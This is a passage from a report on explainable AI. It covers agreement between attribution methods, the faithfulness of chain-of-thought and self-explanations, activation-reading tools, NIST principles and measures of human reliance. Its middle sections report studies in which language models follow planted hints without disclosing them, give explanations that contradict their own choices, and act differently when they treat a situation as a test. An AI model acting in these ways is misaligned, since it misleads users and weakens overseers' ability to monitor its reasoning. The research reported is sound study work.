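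More recent work examines why methods disagree. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six attribution methods on text classifiers, partly with artificial sequences of periods and commas. It found that methods can favor certain words or positions regardless of the task, which would make them disagree even when explaining the same model.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared five kinds of heatmap for three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. The overlap between pairs of maps ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. These scores show partial agreement, but its strength depends on how much of the image the maps highlighted, since two maps that each covered a random half would score about 0.5.

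The best method also depended on the test. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, best matched the areas that pathologists had outlined, while SHAP did best on a removal test of faithfulness. Da Silva takes overlap between different kinds of methods as grounds for confidence, and proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight.

### When agreement supports trust

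Schuster and Boge examine when such confidence is justified. They start from a principle that the biologist Richard Levins put as truth being "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

They add that methods can agree for bad reasons. Two methods that highlight the center of every picture will always agree, so methods should also give different explanations when the cases differ. And if a method gives erratic results, a match with another method may be a coincidence. They conclude that agreement supports trust only if each method is itself robust.

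Each of their formal criteria has two parts. Let z be an input together with the model's output, and let A(z) and B(z) be the explanations from two methods. D measures the distance between two cases, and d measures the distance between two explanations.

| Criterion | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness | Two methods agree on the same case | d(A(z), B(z)) < ε |
| | They differ on very different cases | If D(z, z′) > γ, then d(A(z), B(z′)) > ε′ |
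| Explanation method robustness | One method explains similar cases similarly | If D(z, z′) < η, then d(A(z), A(z′)) < δ |
| | It explains very different cases differently | If D(z, z′) > η′, then d(A(z), A(z′)) > δ′ |

The Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context. If the methods produce different kinds of output, the tester must first convert one into the form of the other, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. Parallel criteria apply to explanations of whole models. Different cases sometimes have the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version of the requirements for very different cases, in which matching explanations only have to be improbable.

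Schuster and Boge present these conditions as necessary and accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. However, the loan model gives reason to doubt that agreement is necessary. Its Shapley values and single-factor drops are both exactly right, yet they differ by 2 points on two factors and would fail any tolerance below 2 points. Schuster and Boge do require the methods to have the same goal, but both methods explain the same denial by giving each factor a number, so on a natural reading they meet this requirement.

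Defining the goal more narrowly would avoid the problem, for example as saying how much the score would fall if one factor changed alone. But then every exact method would give the same numbers, and agreement would show only that the calculations were correct. That is still useful for methods that estimate, such as KernelSHAP, but Schuster and Boge want agreement to show more.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a similarly narrow comparison. They advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output, with the same features, reference and way of removing features, and then to measure the approximation error. They count a difference as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

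### Methods that share an error

The watermark study by Clark and colleagues, in which all five attribution methods made the same mistake, is a good test of the criteria. A rule like da Silva's would have marked the watermark as a high-confidence region even for networks that had learned nothing from it. Schuster and Boge's criteria would expose the error, because networks that work differently should receive different explanations. But this test requires a second network for comparison, which a hospital that buys a single diagnostic system may not have.

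Some methods agree because they are mathematically related. Krishna and colleagues found that Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, and Sarpong and Commey note that, with an all-zero reference, Gradient × Input is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients. Agreement between such methods is weak evidence that their explanations are correct, since an error in what they share would affect both.

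Explanations could meet all of the criteria and still be wrong because of an error outside the methods. Suppose a lender's software swaps the labels on two columns, so that every method reports recent inquiries as "number of accounts". Each method would still give similar explanations for similar files and different ones for different files, and the methods would agree as well as before, but all of them would name the wrong factor. Someone could find the error by changing the number of accounts in a file and seeing that the score stays the same.

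Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. This could be legitimate if it leads to a simpler model. For example, if the lender replaced the joint penalty with separate ones, Shapley values and single-factor drops would match exactly. But developers who train for agreement can no longer use it as an independent check that the explanations are faithful, so they would need other evidence.

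### Explanations that should change sharply

Near a decision boundary, a tiny change in the input can reverse the decision, and a good explanation should reflect this. Suppose each recent inquiry in the loan model adds 0.5 points, up to five inquiries. An applicant with a short history, high utilization, no delinquency and five inquiries scores 6.5 points above the reference. The lender declines only applicants above 6, so an otherwise identical applicant with four inquiries, who scores exactly 6, is approved. The counterfactual "one fewer inquiry would have led to approval" is true for the first applicant but doesn't apply to the second, who was already approved.

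Schuster and Boge can handle this case because they measure the distance between cases by outputs as well as inputs. The two files are nearly identical but have opposite decisions, so the criteria can require different explanations. Schuster and Boge point out that if a tiny change to an input reverses the model's answer while the explanation stays the same, the explanation hides a weakness in the model.

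The tester must still choose the right output for measuring distance. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 0 and 2.5 for one applicant and 2, 2, 0 and 2 for the other. They are similar because they explain the scores, which differ by only 0.5. A tester who measured distance by the decisions instead could wrongly fault these values for being too similar.

The utilization score with a corner at 70% is harder to reconcile with these criteria. Inputs and scores are almost the same just below and just above the corner, so the criteria require similar explanations, but the correct gradient triples. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) proposes comparing the explanation's sensitivity with the prediction's. This makes sense at a decision boundary, where the explanation and the prediction both change sharply, but it would probably still penalize the gradient at the corner, where only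 the explanation changes sharply. The lender could avoid the conflict by telling applicants that each percentage point of utilization adds 0.1 to the score up to 70% and 0.3 above it. That statement is faithful to the model and is the same for applicants on either side of the corner.

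## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. But according to Barez and colleagues, when the researchers traced the model's internal activity during the sum, they found that part of the model worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts calculated. The model's explanation did not mention the lookup table.

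A reader would find nothing suspicious in that account, because the answer, 95, was correct and the school method also gives 95. Anyone with access to a model can recompute a Shapley value or a gradient, but no formula defines a self-explanation. The model produces it in the same way as any other text. People who write about addition describe carrying far more often than lookup tables, so the model was likely to describe carrying however it had reached the answer.

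### Why the text and the computation can differ

A chain of thought is more plausibly an explanation of a model's answer than an account written afterwards, because it can affect the answer. The model writes the chain of thought first, and each step becomes part of the input from which it produces the next. Barez and colleagues give two reasons why the text may still misdescribe the model's computation.

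A language model's explanation of its own reasoning can be incomplete because the model does many things at once, while text presents one step after another. To divide 24 by 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer as a memorized fact, recognize 24 from the multiplication table for 8, and carry out long division. A chain of thought that describes only the long division leaves out the other two routes.

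The routes can also lead to the same answer. In another example, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and still answers 12 after researchers delete the seemingly essential step "144 = 12 × 12". Much of this evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, so the details may differ in larger ones.

More capable models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with a better basic ability to predict text are also better at reasoning without writing out any steps.

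Hard problems are a partial exception. Some researchers argue that a model cannot solve them without intermediate steps, which makes the text part of the computation. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and suggest studying faithfulness task by task. They also cite experiments in which the extra computation from writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve more problems.

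### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They divide this into four conditions. The examples in the table use the right triangle from earlier, with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a failure |
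|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Someone changes a step to say the opposite, and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies 32 into its last step |
| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | The same text never mentions the hint |
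| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards, such as logic | The model calculates the third side as 16, then uses 13 without comment |

One text can fail several conditions. The last example fails both soundness and completeness. A reader who followed its steps literally would get a perimeter of 33, so something the text does not mention must have corrected the error.

An explanation can be complete without describing every internal operation. Barez and colleagues, citing Fleisher's defense of idealization, accept a simplified account if it gets the important causes right. The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails that standard because it omits a whole method that the model used.

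Soundness fits less well with the other three conditions, because if a model reasons badly, a faithful account should show the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. It makes more sense to treat soundness as a standard for the model's reasoning, and the other three as standards for whether the text describes that reasoning correctly.

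### How much research relies on chains of thought

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts, to see how often researchers treat it as a faithful record of a model's reasoning. They used the language model GPT-4o to classify each paper's claims about interpretability, based on excerpts.

In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the model's written steps matching its computation. Most of these papers relied on this match in their methods, for example by reading the steps to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% of all the papers relied on it for safety or deployment. Another 15.2% presented the steps to people as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on them.

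The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in autonomous robotics, at 14 of 37. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too small a sample to distinguish from the average. The survey shows what researchers assumed, and some of them may have been right, but finding out requires testing the explanations.

### Hint tests

In the most common test, researchers add something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint's influence.

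In an early test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct option was in the same position in every example question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations did not mention the position of the options.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave language models explicit hints and measured how often the models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. People still quote these figures, but both models are now several generations old.

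*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's suggestion, the model's own earlier answer and leaked information. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

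For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. The two studies used different prompts and model versions, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But part of the gap may come from how researchers decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) isolated the effect of this decision by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought, all from cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer.

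- The first classifier searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful.
- The second used the same search, then sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. It counted 82.6% as faithful.
- The third was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7% as faithful.

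The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, rose from ninth to third. The gap between the classifiers was much larger for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
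| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked or unauthorized information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |

These gaps are systematic. For the professor's suggestion, the panel method counted 883 cases as faithful that the Sonnet judge did not, while the reverse was true of only 2. Young explains that the classifiers measure different things. The phrase search checks whether the text mentions the hint, while the Sonnet judge checks whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

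Suppose a model notes in its chain of thought that the professor suggested B and continues, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The model mentions the hint but presents the chemistry as the reason. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but the Sonnet judge does not.

Young considers both readings defensible. But dependence is the better standard for someone who uses the text as an explanation. The model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion, so the suggestion probably changed the answer. A student who read the text would wrongly conclude that the chemistry had determined it.

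The true rate may still differ from 69.7%, because the Sonnet judge sometimes accepted very weak evidence. For example, it counted a remark that an answer fitted "the expected format" as a reference to the metadata hint. Young had no human judgments to compare the classifiers with, and recommends reporting the range across several classifiers instead of a single figure.

The result also depends on which text people see. Many models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint:

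| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint in 819 cases and did not mention it in any of the answers. Some of the keywords were common words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may include for unrelated reasons, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, people who read only the answer probably miss most of the information about hints that the chain of thought contains.

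### What hint tests leave out

A hint test checks only whether a model's explanation mentions one planted cause. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model that always mentions the hint may still describe steps that had no effect, or omit other causes. The test can also be too strict, since a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2025.

Other tests delete or reword the steps directly and check whether the answer changes. A changed answer does not prove that the edited step mattered, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Tests that cover part of a photograph have the same problem.

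Researchers can also alter the model instead of the text, for example by training it to unlearn the content of a reasoning step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares this parametric approach to testing faithfulness with the contextual approach, which changes the prompt or the written steps. The two kinds of faithfulness turn out to be related but asymmetric, so training a model to improve one does not guarantee that the other will improve equally. Developers who report that a model has become "more faithful" therefore need to say which test they used.

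### What a self-explanation helps people predict

Hint tests are designed to find failures, and newer models are misled by planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

Suppose a language model assesses whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the answer, and has to predict what the first model will say about a slightly different patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), compares the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions:

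NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is the increase divided by the initial error rate, or 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The predictor was wrong about 30 patients in 100 and is now wrong about 21, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The increase is divided by the initial error rate because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also 9 points, but it removes 90% of the errors. A negative value means that explanations make predictions worse.

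The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. For most topics, the second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids medically impossible patients. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

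Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, whereas anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

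Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single pair of answers could be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this variation limits prediction. For Qwen3-32B, it capped the possible gain at 77.8%, but the model's explanations achieved only 35.6%, so most of what they failed to convey was predictable in principle.

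### Whether predictive value amounts to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the reasonable principle that a faithful explanation should help people predict a model's behavior on related inputs. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful to the computation. A reader who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries digits would correctly predict its answers to similar sums, as long as the model got them right. The explanation would pass a test based on those sums even though it is wrong about the method. NSG could not be calculated for such a test, because a predictor that can add would make no errors without the explanation, and the formula would divide by zero.

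Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any plausible explanation might help a predictor. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take these drops as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

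The drop was small, which supports a more cautious reading. The substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the original gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's computation. Most of the predictive value must come from something another capable model can supply, such as general knowledge of which symptoms suggest heart disease. The remaining advantage might reflect self-knowledge, but a simpler possibility is that a model relies on the same beliefs about heart disease when it explains as when it answers. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than an outsider's would, even if it had no record of how it reached them.

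Whether predictive value is enough depends on what the explanation is for. A patient who wants to know whether a different age would have changed the assessment needs only a correct prediction, regardless of how the model reached its answer, but a developer who wants to fix a model's arithmetic needs to know about the lookup table.

When a model explains its answer by saying what change to the input would reverse it, people can check the explanation by making that change and running the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten models this way. Each model made a small edit to a text, such as a movie review, that was meant to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited text. The share of edits that reversed the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model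 size.

The wording of the request also mattered. When a model was told to identify the key evidence first, its edits more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the classification less often, so the explanations looked more human but were less faithful. All ten models came from older families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

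*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their self-descriptions are consistent with their behavior. In the car dilemma, developers could either train the model to say that the pedestrians' sex influenced its choice or train it to follow the principle it stated. Either would make the explanation a better guide to the model's choices, but only the second would change those choices.

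### Turning internal activity into text

Some researchers try to avoid self-explanation by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. The strongest evidence comes from changing these activations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had misidentified the activity, the answer would probably not have changed to California's capital. But this work takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

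Natural language autoencoders are meant to be faster. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation into a short description in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

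FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Similarly, a courier may be able to find the right parcel from the description "the parcel with the blue label" without learning what is inside. The training method does not itself require the descriptions to be meaningful. They stay readable because the developers first train the system on summaries written by Claude and then penalize it for drifting from that style.

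Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, says the method turns Claude's thoughts into text. The evidence does not support a claim that strong, although the announcement also warns that the text it produces can be wrong. Anthropic reads this text for general themes and looks for independent confirmation.

The method has been useful when researchers could confirm what it suggested. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, and the descriptions showed the model treating such a user as Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses. In another test, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the difference back into activations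 and added it to the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect an internal state to the model's behavior, but argue that they do not show whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else.

Developers now use internal evidence to explain the behavior of their newest models. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the behavior of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal evidence linked a specific choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. cheema complains that Anthropic's report includes little about how this awareness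 changed the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld's objection to similar earlier findings may also apply, because the same internal activity could represent an artificial-sounding prompt instead of a belief about being tested.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help people explain ordinary behavior. They collected thousands of unexpected responses and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. For example, the names of two values led Google's Gemma-3-27B to misread code that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the values were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

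The researchers then gave another language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Access to natural language autoencoders or either of two other tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the cause and the behavior, but they presented one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered. The descriptions could still be true, since a true description of a single activation may not show what would happen if the prompt changed. But they were little help in answering the question a user would probably ask.

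Karvonen and colleagues got better results by showing models their own conversations and training them to predict whether a given edit would change their behavior. The models improved on new kinds of prompts and on hint tests, neither of which the training had included. Training them to explain the causes of their behavior in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results.

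## Transparency: whether people can understand and check an explanation

A faithful and stable explanation must also be transparent, which means its recipients can understand it, check it, and learn how the provider produced it and where it fails. People also call a model transparent if anyone can inspect its workings, but an inspectable model can still come with a poor explanation. For example, a printout of the 250-tree fraud model would not help an analyst review one suspicious payment.

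Simple wording doesn't guarantee that people can understand and check an explanation either. The loan notice listing "past delinquency" and "recent credit inquiries" is easy to read, but many applicants would wrongly conclude that fixing either problem would have led to approval. They can compare the delinquency with their own records, but they can't run the model to find out whether it affected the decision.

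A more transparent notice might add: "These reasons come from comparing your file with a typical approved applicant's, and a different comparison could give different reasons. Fixing only one of the reasons listed here would not have changed the decision, but lower card utilization would have. You can ask us to rerun the model on a corrected file." To find out whether applicants understand the notice, the lender could ask them what they would change before applying again, which is a harder test than asking whether the notice was clear.

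### The NIST principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has published principles for AI systems that are meant to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them as follows:

| Principle | Requirement | Closest term in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | None, since any explanation will do |
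| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | Understanding, one part of transparency |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works | Faithfulness |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough | None, since this concerns the system |

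The Explanation principle is so easy to satisfy that even the faulty software that gave "insufficient income" as the reason for every denial would meet it. Whether an explanation meets the Meaningful principle depends on the audience, and what people find meaningful can change as they gain experience with a system. To illustrate knowledge limits, Phillips and colleagues imagine a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. The classifier should indicate that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the classifier should indicate that it cannot identify the species.

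The four principles leave out part of what transparency requires. A model can be operating well within its limits when the method that explains it is not. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations based on a simpler substitute model tend to be less accurate near the original model's decision boundary, where cases are least obvious and people most need help. Explanation methods therefore need their own knowledge limits. The principles also do not require that recipients be able to check an explanation, although Phillips and colleagues describe interactive explanations that let people submit their own queries.

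No later version has replaced the 2021 wording. NIST's *AI Research* (2020), a web page last updated in March 2026, still lists the 2021 report as the final version. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a broader risk management framework that NIST is now revising, lists "explainable and interpretable" and "accountable and transparent" as two of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A newer international specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, describes methods that can meet the different aims that developers, policymakers and end users have for explanations. The US standards committee INCITS (2026) has adopted it.

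### The conflict between faithful and understandable

Schuster and Boge argue that simplifying an explanation makes it less faithful. Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that no explanation of a complex model can be both faithful and understandable, which they call the deep-superficial paradox. They think superficial explanations, such as a bar chart of the most important features, can be worse than useless because people then believe that they understand the system.

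Phillips and colleagues accept that the two aims can conflict but, like Schuster and Boge, think the right level of detail depends on the context. A neuroscience professor would explain a new finding in technical detail to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends. A public alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives almost no detail about why forecasters issued it. This makes it a less accurate explanation by some measures, but being brief helps people act quickly.

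Like the rationalization objection, the paradox does not cover every explanation. A statement about one decision, such as "lower card utilization would have led to approval", can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything about the model, even if the model is a neural network. The paradox applies fully only to explanations meant to convey how a whole model works. An auditor can't learn from a true statement about one applicant whether a network ever penalizes people for where they live.

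Afroogh and colleagues are still right that short explanations can create false confidence. An applicant who learns that lower credit utilization would have led to approval might advise a friend to pay down a card, but in the loan model, lower utilization makes no difference for someone with a long credit history. A short explanation therefore needs to make clear which cases it covers.

Another way to ease the conflict is to let people start with a short answer and ask for more. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that interactive explanations contributed most to users' understanding but were the least common. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its output. Chatbots now do this routinely, but their answers are self-explanations and may not match the computation that produced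 the output.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. Researchers can measure both as rates:

over-reliance = wrong AI answers that the person follows / all wrong AI answers

under-reliance = right AI answers that the person rejects / all right AI answers

Each rate covers either the cases where the AI was right or the cases where it was wrong. A single figure for how often people follow the AI would not show whether they followed right or wrong answers. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor follows it in 80, the doctor may have followed all 80 right answers and no wrong ones, or 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones.

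For yes-or-no questions, the two rates and the AI's accuracy, a, determine how often the person makes the correct decision:

correct decisions = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

In the invented example below, a doctor reads 100 scans with the help of an AI system. The example compares an explanation that is only persuasive with one that helps the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

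| | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions if the AI is right on 80 scans | Correct decisions if the AI is right on 40 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 25% | 40% | 72 | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 10% | 55% | 81 | 63 |
| Informative explanation | 15% | 15% | 85 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor 15 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. The doctor is no better at telling good advice from bad, but makes nine more correct decisions when the AI is usually right and three fewer when it is usually wrong. A model with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about most patients of one kind.

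Better decisions alone therefore do not show that an explanation improved someone's judgment. The gap between how often the person follows right answers and how often they follow wrong ones also has to widen. In the example, this gap is 35 points without an explanation, 35 with the persuasive one and 70 with the informative one.

People can partly distinguish correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones without any explanation. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), 121 people, who were not required to have lending expertise, judged loan applications with AI recommendations. They followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones even when they saw no explanation. Without a comparison group that sees no explanation, researchers could easily attribute this ability to the explanation.

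Researchers also have to separate reliance from agreement. A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI has not necessarily relied on it if she would have made that mistake alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats each case as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and measures reliance by how often people choose the AI's answer when the two differ. It also compares their results with the best they could have achieved using the information they had.

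### Why ratings of trust cannot replace these rates

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with its explanations. These ratings are easier to collect than reliance rates, but a single rating cannot show whether someone follows the system in the right cases. Two people who trust an AI system equally may also rely on it differently if one is more self-confident. According to one older study cited in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

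A "placebo" explanation contains no useful information, such as "the system denied this application after analyzing the applicant's data". Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported similar levels of trust in a system whether they received a placebo or a real explanation, so the content of the real explanation cannot have been responsible for their trust. Developers who relied on these ratings might conclude that their explanations worked when a placebo would have earned similar ratings.

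Doctors' opinions of explanations can also be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors chose prescriptions for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They rated the usefulness of the AI's explanations about 2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed its suggestions.

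A fall in trust is just as hard to interpret. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbots that apologized for sexist responses. When the apology explained the cause, such as the training data, people saw it as an excuse and trusted the chatbot less. The lower trust may have been warranted, but a trust rating does not show whether people made better decisions.

### Explanations that raise reliance on right and wrong answers

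Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. Afroogh and colleagues report that in studies of these models, explanations made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect responses. This matches the persuasive explanation in the table. If a chatbot is usually right, such explanations may improve users' decisions on average, but they leave users less protected when it is wrong.

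Making explanations more accurate may not solve this. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. For example, software that wrongly diagnoses pneumonia might correctly describe a cloudy area in the left lung. A doctor who sees the cloudy area on the X-ray may then accept the diagnosis, although something else caused the cloudiness.

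People also did worse when the AI's advice was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice, because people could then treat mistakes in the explanation as a warning about the answer. This is awkward for developers, since an accurate explanation of a wrong answer may remove that warning. Such an explanation may also be unfaithful, because the model may have ignored the cloudy area.

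### A trial with deliberately biased AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations can help clinicians notice that a model is using the wrong evidence. The trial recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had contributed to each case.

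All participants first saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
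|---|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

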